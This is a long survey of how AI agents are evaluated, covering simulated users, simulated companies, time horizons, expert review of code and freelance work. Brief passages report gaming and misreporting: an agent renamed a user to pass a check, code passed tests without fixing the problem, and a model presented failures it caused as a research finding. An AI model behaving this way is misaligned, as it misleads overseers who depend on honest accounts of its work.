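The gap between static and live scores almost disappears for decisions, which often depend on one judgment about the scene. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on the live decision tasks (85%) than on the static questions (70%). The gap is widest for preventing mistakes. In one task, a user is about to put bread dough in the oven without scoring it first. The static question is whether the assistant should interrupt and what is wrong, which marks the moment as worth checking. In the live version, the assistant must notice the moment itself, after watching the user do many things correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75% on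 the static questions about preventing mistakes and 15% on the live tasks.

Some of the difference arises because a static question about guidance requires only the next instruction, while the live task requires every instruction to succeed. If success rates compound across steps, a model that gives a good instruction 44% of the time would rarely finish a task with several steps. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of interaction less cleanly than Laban and Hayashi's does, but it shows how far a score on questions about a task can overstate success at the task itself, even when the scenes are identical.

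### Follow-up requests

Users also tend to ask for something else after the first answer. In Gholami, King and Flanigan's *ToolTurns* (2026), each of 2,620 conversations contains a vague opening request and two follow-ups. One user asks when "a big game" is coming up, and the agent has to find out that this means a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October before it can look up the date. A simulated user supplies the missing details and invents follow-ups that build on the agent's replies.

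| Agent | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 26.0% |

All nine agents tested did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request. Opus 4.8 resolved 69.6% of requests overall. If its successes had been independent, it would have completed 34% of conversations. It completed 39.8%, so its failures clustered somewhat in the same conversations.

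The decline has at least two explanations besides trouble with context. The follow-ups are different questions and may be harder. Also, the model judge is given only the tool results from the current request. If an agent correctly reuses a date it found earlier, the judge may find no evidence for the date and mark the answer wrong. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the decline this causes.

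A separate model judge rated how well each agent conducted the conversation, including its consistency and efficiency. These ratings correlated only weakly with the agents' success rates (rank correlation 0.23), so a high rating was a poor sign that the user had got what they asked for. GPT-5.4 mini had the best overall rating and the second-lowest success rate, partly because it made few tool calls.

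### When asking a question lowers the score

A good assistant sometimes has to ask before it acts, but a scoring rule can put models that ask at a disadvantage. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, examined the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely cited ranking of models' ability to use tools. In half of its 800 items, one turn lacks something the model needs, such as the name of the stock the user wants to buy. Under the leaderboard's own definition, the model should then ask for it or say what is missing.

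The scoring program skips the turn where the user's request is missing a fact, so on that turn a model gets no credit for asking and loses no points for guessing and placing an order. The user is a fixed script that supplies the missing fact on the next turn, whatever the model did, and never answers a question. If the model then asks for confirmation instead of placing the order, it fails the whole item, because that turn requires a tool call. The leaderboard's maintainers once checked the incomplete turn but dropped the check after eight days, choosing to test whether the model performs correctly after it has the information.

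Liu and Han used 223 pairs of items, each with a complete and an incomplete version, to measure whether models act when they have what they need and hold back when they don't. Only attempts to change something, such as placing an order or moving a file, counted as acting, so a model could look things up without penalty. A model that always acts or never acts scores 50%.

| Model | Official score on the incomplete items | Acts when the request is complete | Holds back when it is incomplete | Average of the last two |
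|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 made the best decisions of the seven models but came sixth on the official score. Its lead on decisions is small, and the top six models' margins of error overlap. Changing the prompt gave stronger evidence that the two measures differ. When Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions, its official scores rose by 13.5 and 16 points on the two kinds of incomplete item, but the quality of its decisions did not clearly change. When a value was missing, it attempted to act on 22.8% of turns, up from 11.4%. Telling Gemma 4 31B to ask first improved its decisions by 4.5 points but did not significantly raise its official score.

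Part of GPT-5.4's gain was legitimate, because the instruction also stopped it from giving up on later turns. But a developer who tuned a model to this score would have a reason to discourage it from asking questions. In the payroll job, such a model would be more likely to guess whether Ben's rate includes tax and then send the money.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

Simulated users make these experiments easy to repeat, but they may be easier or harder to work with than people. Laban and Hayashi read several hundred of their simulated conversations and found simulation errors in fewer than 5%. They argue that their results probably understate the losses with real users, because their simulated user always eventually supplies everything the model needs. The results could instead overstate those losses, because the simulated user never objects to a wrong answer. A person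 who reads "three hours" might point out that the snowballs are melting.

Real developers are less helpful than most simulations assume. Wu and colleagues analysed 13,530 commercial coding-assistant sessions in which the code changed. Only 19% began with a clear description of the problem and a correct idea of its cause, and fewer than 1% stayed that way for five turns on the same problem. The researchers then tested agents with a user who was always clear and correct and with a more realistic one. A fix scored 1 on the first of five turns, 0.8 on the second, and so on down to 0 for failure. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.656 with the ideal user and 0.580 with the realistic one. Opus 5 scored only 0.020 lower with the realistic user, and Kimi K3 scored slightly higher. An idealised user can therefore make the test easier and also change how agents compare.

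Simulated users also say things that make little sense in context. In a sample of 1,272 messages from the ToolTurns simulator, an automatic checker flagged 43% for problems such as repeating an earlier message or ignoring what the agent had just said. Rewriting reduced the defects in the altered messages from 335 to 197. Human readers preferred the rewritten version in 63% of 120 pairs, which is an improvement but doesn't guarantee that the messages are realistic.

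The most direct comparison of simulated users with people is more encouraging. Wang and colleagues had three participants take the simulated person's place on 36 of the InteractiveWorld tasks, with four assistants. Average success rates with the participants were within seven percentage points of those with the simulated person. With Fable 5.1 as the assistant, the simulated person had the same outcome as a participant on 84% of tasks, and two participants had the same outcome as each other on 85%. But the person, simulated or real, only had to carry out instructions in a simulator, and didn't have to decide what to tell the assistant or whether to trust it.

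### Members of the public seeking medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a randomised trial at the University of Oxford led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to decide what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

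| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Many participants did not tell the model about important symptoms, and the models often mentioned a relevant condition that the participant did not include in the final answer. Models also gave both good and bad suggestions, and the participant had to choose between them.

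The researchers also repeated the test with simulated patients, the usual substitute for real participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, far more often than the real people did, so a simulation alone would have made the models look much more useful to the public.

Critics object that the participants were not ill and had less reason to be thorough than a worried patient. The models also date from 2024, and later ones may ask better questions. Random assignment makes the comparison with the control group strong evidence about those three models, but it doesn't show how current ones would perform. Even so, the trial shows that a high score in one test format doesn't guarantee a high score in another, because the same models and scenarios produced 94.9% in one format and less than 34.5% in the other.

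### Mathematicians and programmers

Expert users can judge a model's replies better than the public can, but they may still value something other than correctness. In *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* (2024), Collins, Jiang and colleagues asked people ranging from undergraduates to professors to work on university-level proofs with InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Participants rated each reply for correctness and helpfulness. The two ratings usually rose and fell together, with notable exceptions. A correct reply can merely restate a definition, while a flawed one can contain the idea the user needed. Grading a complete proof would not measure this helpfulness. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the ratings are little guide to how useful a model would be to a mathematician today.

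Users can also be wrong about whether a model helped them. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. They randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

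The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer (95% interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time reading and correcting code they didn't use. The result applies to experts on large, familiar projects, where an assistant can help least, and doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general.

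METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These results suggested a speedup rather than the slowdown found in early 2025, but METR considered the figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks for which they expected it to help most, so the trial could not measure the size of the effect well.

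### An AI system that asks the questions

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reported much better results from an interactive medical test. In the study, published in *Science* in October, Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians had to ask questions and order tests before diagnosing simulated cases.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
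| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier version of the test in the same format. The doctor or AI system receives a few sentences about a patient. A model with access to the full case file answers questions and reports test results, but only when asked. Physicians in that version averaged 20% on the hard cases, and critics pointed out that they had no access to reference materials. In the 2026 study, physicians had reference materials for those cases, and the system still gave more than twice as many correct diagnoses as they did.

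These results are strong evidence against the general claim that models do well only when they are given all the facts. MAI-DxO had to choose which facts to obtain, and it chose better than the physicians did. However, MAI-DxO is a harness that makes a model weigh competing diagnoses and the value of each test, so its score describes the whole system, not just the model. The physicians were also generalists who could not examine a patient or call a specialist.

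The Oxford participants had to work out which symptoms mattered, describe them and decide which advice to follow. In Microsoft's test, by contrast, the AI system led the questioning, the simulated source gave clear answers from a case file, and the system's own diagnosis counted as the result. The models also belong to different generations, so the two studies can't show how much of the difference in results comes from better models and how much from removing the untrained user. A trial that gave MAI-DxO to members of the public and scored their final decisions could separate the two.

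## Long tasks in simulated workplaces

Tests with a simulated user measure how an agent handles one conversation. Office work also involves shared files, business software, deadlines and colleagues who each know part of what the agent needs. Researchers have therefore built simulated companies, where an agent can work for hours without harming a real company and a program can check the result.

### Building the company and checking the work

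*TheAgentCompany* (2024), by Frank Xu, Yufan Song and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, is an early example. It simulates a software company with working programs for storing files, hosting code, tracking projects and chatting, and uses language models to play the agent's coworkers. Each of the 175 tasks starts from a fixed state, so every agent finds the same files and messages.

Newer designs also generate the company's past. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), a language model expands a short specification of the business into a detailed profile. A generator then creates employees with dated job histories and matching access rights, followed by transactions, reports and emails. The generator links each document mentioned in a task to an exact version and its underlying data, and rejects the whole company if any link is missing. Without this check, two reports might give different sales figures,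 and the grader could mark a right answer wrong.

The agent reads and changes the company's records only through tools. When it stops, hidden checks compare the records with what they should contain. In the payroll job, a good test would check each payment as well as the total.

The checks also have to cover things the agent shouldn't have done. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, checks for forbidden actions, changes to unrelated records and disclosures made without the required identity check. A model judge assesses only the content of the agent's replies and can't overrule the other checks.

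Checks on the end state can still miss a bad method. One agent in *TheAgentCompany* couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it renamed another user to match that colleague's name. A check only for a message to someone with that name would have passed the agent.

### Checkpoints and partial credit

If a task takes hours, a plain pass or fail says little about how far the agent got. Many simulated workplaces therefore award points at checkpoints, which are intermediate results that a program or a model judge can verify. Suppose the payroll job has five checkpoints, worth one point each:

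| Checkpoint | Agent's points |
|---|---|
| Opens both timesheets | 1 |
| Asks whether Ben's rate includes tax | 1 |
| Pays Ana and Ben the right amounts | 0 |
| Records the payments it made | 1 |
| Sends both of them a payslip | 1 |

The agent earns 80% of the points but completes 0% of tasks, and the checkpoint it missed was the one that mattered most to the job. *TheAgentCompany* compromises by giving half of the score for the share of points earned and the other half only for full completion, so this run would score 40%.

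An average based on that rule can hide large differences between agents. An agent that completes four tasks in ten and earns nothing on the rest scores 40%, and so does an agent that gets 80% of the way through every task but never finishes one. The first may be useful to someone who can tell which tasks it completed. The second is useful only if a person can find and fix the remaining fault faster than they could do the job from scratch.

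The best model in the original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24.0% of the tasks and scored 34.4% with partial credit. Under the scoring rule, it must have earned about 45% of the available points on average.

Whether a task counts as complete can depend on a threshold. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 long command-line tasks, counts a task as passed if the agent earns at least 95% of the possible reward. It reports the average reward separately.

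### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from Dawn Song's group at the University of California, Berkeley, and its partners, applied automatic scoring to a much wider range of work. Its tasks came from more than 250 industry experts, who submitted projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. Reviewers screened the proposals, engineers turned them into runnable tasks, and other experts checked the reference answers and the scoring limits. At launch, the collection had 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, although 323 still awaited their final check. The team released only 150 publicly, to make it harder for developers to train models on the tasks.

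The agent works on a remote computer with the input files and professional software, but can't see the reference files. The most common scoring method starts with a condition the work must meet. For instance, a program for a cutting machine scores zero if it would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the finished surface would be. Work that meets the condition gets a score for quality. The organisers use a model judge only where they have no alternative, as with some video clips, and then ask it narrow yes-or-no questions.

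When Agents' Last Exam launched in June 2026, the best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, fully solved 24.0% of the public tasks. On the 38 hardest tasks, no combination solved more than one, and most solved none. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an established test of command-line work, but only 23.3% on the 105 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that run on Linux alone. Scores also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 20.4% of the tasks in Cursor and 13.2% in Claude Code.

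Scores rose within months. The table compares the paper's scores with those on the archived leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page. The partial-credit figure for June is a weighted average of the paper's scores on its three difficulty tiers.

| Model and harness | Fully solved | Hardest tier fully solved | Average with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, June paper | 24.0% | 0% | About 42% |
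| GPT-5.5 in Codex, leaderboard | 26.6% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 34.2% | 10.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 38.2% | 15.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-5.5 scores higher on the leaderboard than in the paper, so not all of the rise since June comes from better models. Each task on the hardest tier is worth 2.6 points, so Opus 5.5's 15.8% amounts to six tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the model's result on Agents' Last Exam as 59.3% without saying what kind of score it is. The figure matches the leaderboard's average with partial credit. The share of tasks fully solved had risen by about ten points, but comparing 59.3% with the 24.0% in the paper would suggest that performance had more than doubled. In the same table, OpenAI labels its result on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, as a partial score.

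A newer version of the exam makes scores even harder to compare. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page covers 122 public tasks. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 42.6% of them, eight points more than on the first version. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 47.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. Some of the apparent doubling since June therefore comes from the change of tasks, but the best agents now fully solve nearly half of the current set.

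### A full workday

Agents' Last Exam gives an agent one project at a time. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour workdays, each in a company with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent has routine duties and a cross-department project, parts of which only its colleagues can complete. New events occur during the day, so the agent has to change its priorities while keeping track of what it has asked colleagues to do.

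A program checks the business outcomes, the timing and whether the agent did anything prohibited. The agent solves a day only if it completes every required duty and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

The strict rule magnifies differences between models. If a day had ten equally hard and independent duties, a model that completed each one 85% of the time would solve about 20% of days, and raising that rate to 96% would bring it close to Fable 5.2's score. This is only an illustration, because the real number of duties varies and their outcomes aren't independent. With only 56 days tested, the 95% interval for Fable's score is roughly 57% to 80%. Still, Fable got through more than two thirds of the days without a serious mistake, which is strong evidence that models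 can score well on more than short, separate questions.

Results are worse for programming inside an organisation. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) put agents in simulated engineering companies with 26 colleagues and gave them 101 assignments, each with only a brief handover. The agents had to collect the requirements from colleagues and records, resolve contradictions and write the code. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the new features but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

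Supplying every requirement at the start raised the share of tests passed by about 16 points for GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, but didn't raise the share of assignments completed. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment with split instructions, giving a model all the facts at once was the reliable remedy. In the simulated workplace, agents still had trouble finishing the work after they had the facts.

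### METR's time horizon

Percentage scores from different simulated workplaces are hard to compare because each depends on how difficult the designers made the tasks. METR's time horizon instead describes an agent by the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Their 170 tasks ranged from single steps that take a few seconds to research-engineering problems that take eight hours. METR timed people on many of the tasks and estimated the time for others.

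For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If t is the human time and h the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is:

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The chance of success is one half at t = h, and a larger b makes it fall more sharply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/b). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons, 59 and 15 minutes, imply that b is about 1. The curve then gives it a 66% chance on a half-hour task and 33% on a two-hour task. Ord's half-life model uses a different curve for the same kind of data.

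An agent with a one-hour horizon fails on half of the tasks that take people an hour. The horizon does not measure how long the agent works, which may be only five minutes, or how long people can leave it alone.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but by the next month it was again short of tasks that were hard enough. It estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR already had this difficulty before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2 existed.

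METR also tested whether the trend holds on messier work. It scored its longer tasks on 16 features of real jobs, such as a changing environment or mistakes that are hard to undo. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than task length alone would predict, but they had improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. The test did not cover very messy work, because no task had more than half of the 16 features.

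Human time also depends on who does the task. On problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Most of the human times in the suite come from people with relevant skills but no prior knowledge of the project, so a task that counts as five hours could take an employee who knows the project less than one.

The measure mainly covers software tasks with automatic scoring, and horizons can be very different for other kinds of tasks. In 2025, METR estimated that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Unlike ORGWorld, the suite doesn't test whether an agent can coordinate with colleagues.

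### The first decisive error

A score shows that a run failed but not where. To find out, researchers read the transcript, the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and tool results. They look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, often called the decisive error. In the payroll job, this would be the first wrong multiplication that leads to a wrong payment, and the false entry in the accounts would be a consequence.

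Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues built the Who&When dataset for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected transcripts of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the agent responsible and the decisive step. Language models did poorly at the same task. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time. Models were better at finding the agent when they read the whole transcript at once, and better at finding the step when they went through it step by step.

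*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (2025), by Kunlun Zhu, Zijia Liu and colleagues, also classifies errors by cause. Its dataset, AgentErrorBench, covers household tasks, web shopping and general-assistant questions, and attributes errors to memory, reflection (judging one's own progress), planning, action or the surrounding system. The paper's debugging method was 17 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative at locating the critical step. Giving agents the resulting feedback raised task success by up to 26% in relative terms, which suggests that locating errors can be useful even when it is unreliable.

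These datasets can't establish how often one early mistake makes a run fail. They contain only failures, so they leave out every run in which an agent made the same mistake and recovered. Searching every transcript for a decisive error also makes it seem as though each failure had a single cause. If an agent pays Ana the wrong amount and separately overlooks Ben's tax, correcting only one of those mistakes would not make the run succeed.

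To test whether a suspected error caused a failure, researchers need to go back to that step, correct it and rerun the agent several times. They also need to rerun it from the same point without the correction, because another attempt might succeed anyway. If 70% of the corrected runs succeed and 50% of the uncorrected ones do, the correction adds only 20 percentage points. To find out whether agents fail longer tasks for different reasons, researchers need to vary the task length, as *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) does.

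The most common errors depend on the type of work. When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code on Agents' Last Exam, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They attribute most of these failures to a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents often wrote their own scripts instead of using the software an expert would choose, even though graphical software was the main tool for 34% of the public tasks.

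In SWE-CoWork, agents more often lost track of requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 addressed 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents didn't follow up when a colleague put off a question, and they left features incomplete after learning what to build. Of the requirements they reported as finished, 31% failed their tests. Many of these are failures of memory and checking, which better planning alone would not have prevented.

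### What the simulations leave out

Test designers usually give the agent the files it needs, which does part of the job for it. *WorkWorlds* (2026) instead builds a simulated company before the task and lets the agent see everything the employee could see. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with materials prepared by experts, but only 68.0% with the employee's full materials. The experts' choices also matter, because two experts may build quite different environments for the same task.

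Employees also have to handle many tasks at once. Microsoft's *CORPGEN* gave computer-using agents dozens of interleaved tasks that could require more than 1,000 steps in total. Baseline agents completed 16.7% of their tasks at a quarter of the full load and 8.7% at the full load. Both rates are low compared with those of ORGWorld's best models, but the drop shows that an agent's score on separate tasks can overstate how well it would do when handling many together.

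Work without an agreed answer needs human review, so automatically graded benchmarks leave it out. Agents' Last Exam, for example, accepts the task of reproducing an existing game but rejects one such as designing a role-playing game with monsters, because there is nothing objective to check. This excludes deciding what would make a good game, which is a large part of a designer's job.

Simulated colleagues are also more predictable than real ones. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) classifies a benchmark as organisational if it has a workplace setting or includes other people or agents whose roles, information or interests matter. ORGWorld and SWE-CoWork both simulate colleagues with separate responsibilities, but SWE-CoWork's designers control how willing its simulated colleagues are to collaborate. A real colleague may withhold information to protect a budget, or stop answering an agent that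 has wasted their time before.

Most simulations reset after each task. As *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out, tests of independent tasks can't show whether an agent has learned from the previous task. They also miss damage that appears later. An ORGWorld day ends after nine hours, before anyone has to work from the files the agent left.

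## Experts judge delivered work

An automatic check covers only what its designer thought of, so it can pass work that the user may object to, such as code that runs correctly but will be hard to maintain. Researchers have therefore shown agents' work to the kinds of people who would normally receive it, including software maintainers, clients, employers and scientists. These reviewers can reject a result for problems that an automatic check misses, but they see little of how the agent worked, so they can't grade its steps.

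### Code changes that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source software projects. An agent gets the project's code from before the fix and has to change it to solve the problem. The change counts as a success if it passes the unit tests. In a real project, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the official version.

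In March 2026, METR published a comparison of the two kinds of verdict. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which supply 95 of the 500 problems, reviewed 296 changes written by five models. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes, which the projects had merged. METR did not tell them where any change came from.

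The maintainers applied their usual standards, with two exceptions. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks, so METR told them the changes had passed a set of tests. They also ignored whether a change came with new tests, which favoured the agents because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written fixes, although the projects had previously merged all of them. Much of the disagreement seems to concern details, since the maintainers rated about 85% of these fixes as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

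On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, but the maintainers would have merged their changes on only about 21%. The adjustment narrows this gap from 35 percentage points to 24, with a standard error of 2.7. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. A check of 31 such changes across 27 problems supports this assumption, since the tests had rejected a valid change on only one problem.

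Dividing by 0.68 is exact if maintainers reject 32% of good changes, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. They accepted about 37% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, so dividing gives an estimate that 55% were good. If maintainers also accepted 10% of bad changes, correcting for both kinds of error would lower that estimate to 47%. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 fixes, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap anywhere from about 18 to 30 points. The gap is therefore real, but its size is less certain than the standard error suggests.

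The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. A third group worked but fell short on quality, for instance because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Code that passes the tests without fixing the problem is the closest software equivalent to a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning. Since some changes were rejected mainly for quality, code that doesn't work explains only part of the gap.

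The mix of these faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its changes passed the tests without fixing the problem. On many problems where earlier models failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus failed only on code quality, so its test score rose but its acceptance rate barely did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

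Test scores also rose about 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance did, which would mean the gap is widening. The evidence for this is weak, because the standard error is 5.5 points. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance seemed to rise faster than test scores.

Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no reviewer comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the change and resubmit it. METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what models can do, and thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. Feedback might also recover much of the loss, since agents in UserSWE, the coding test with a simulated user, solved far more tasks over several turns than on the first. But that user complained about faults the tests had found,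 and a maintainer's objections to style may be harder to satisfy.

The 24-point gap in METR's study shows how far a test-based score could overstate usefulness in 2025, on small jobs where the human fix changed about 17 lines on average. It doesn't describe current models, because the newest model in the study is now more than a year old. METR suggests that the gap makes the slowdown in its early-2025 developer trial slightly less surprising. Some newer benchmarks, such as FrontierCode 2.0, don't rely on tests alone.

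### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. One project is an interactive dashboard for exploring World Happiness Report data, and another is an animated advertisement for a tree-services company. Evaluators compare the agent's files with those a paid professional delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

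At launch, Scale AI reported a failure rate of 97.5%. Most successes were creative audio and image projects, such as sound effects and logos, along with some reports and data work. Agents could make something new from a simple prompt but failed when a brief required complex editing or many exact steps. Scale AI concluded that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation.

The best score has risen from 2.5% at launch to 41.3%, which Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.2 about a year later. At that score, a client would still reject more than half of the model's work.

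A smaller improvement in the underlying skills could produce a rise this steep. A project counts only if the whole of it is good enough, so small gains on each part multiply, as they do on ORGWorld's workdays.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do the work of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first of its Automation Reports, from October. The report grew out of an attempt by an Epoch researcher, Anson Ho, to automate their own job. AI failed every task in that attempt.

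Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

The graders used a rubric of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

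The leading models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work where they had to judge what was worth doing or showing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart so crowded that its point was unclear. An Epoch designer given the same task produced a simple one.

GPT-6 Astra made a more serious error in a pilot study of other language models. It set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This interpretation was unsound because the low budget had caused the failures. The percentage itself was correct, so a grader checking only the calculation would have passed the work.

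Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch has partly automated this job in its daily work. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the test useful but lowers the average. If Epoch had kept the chart task and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's average over 12 tasks would have been about 68%. A reader who follows only the averages could therefore miss some of the progress.

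In November, a second report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that models can't be relied on to grade their own work on tasks like these.

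### Research that the original authors graded

Scientific research is harder to grade than a chart because few people know enough about any one question. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two teams that had each written a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published it. The researchers gave an agent each paper's central question, without the paper or its findings, and asked members of the original teams to grade the agent's answer as conference reviewers would. In this "shadow evaluation", the agent couldn't look up the answer because the papers were unpublished, and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

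One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to build a detector for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, to flag new data that differ from the data the model learned from. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credit for GPU experiments.

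| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The agents didn't get stuck in a loop of errors, although nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction expected them to. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

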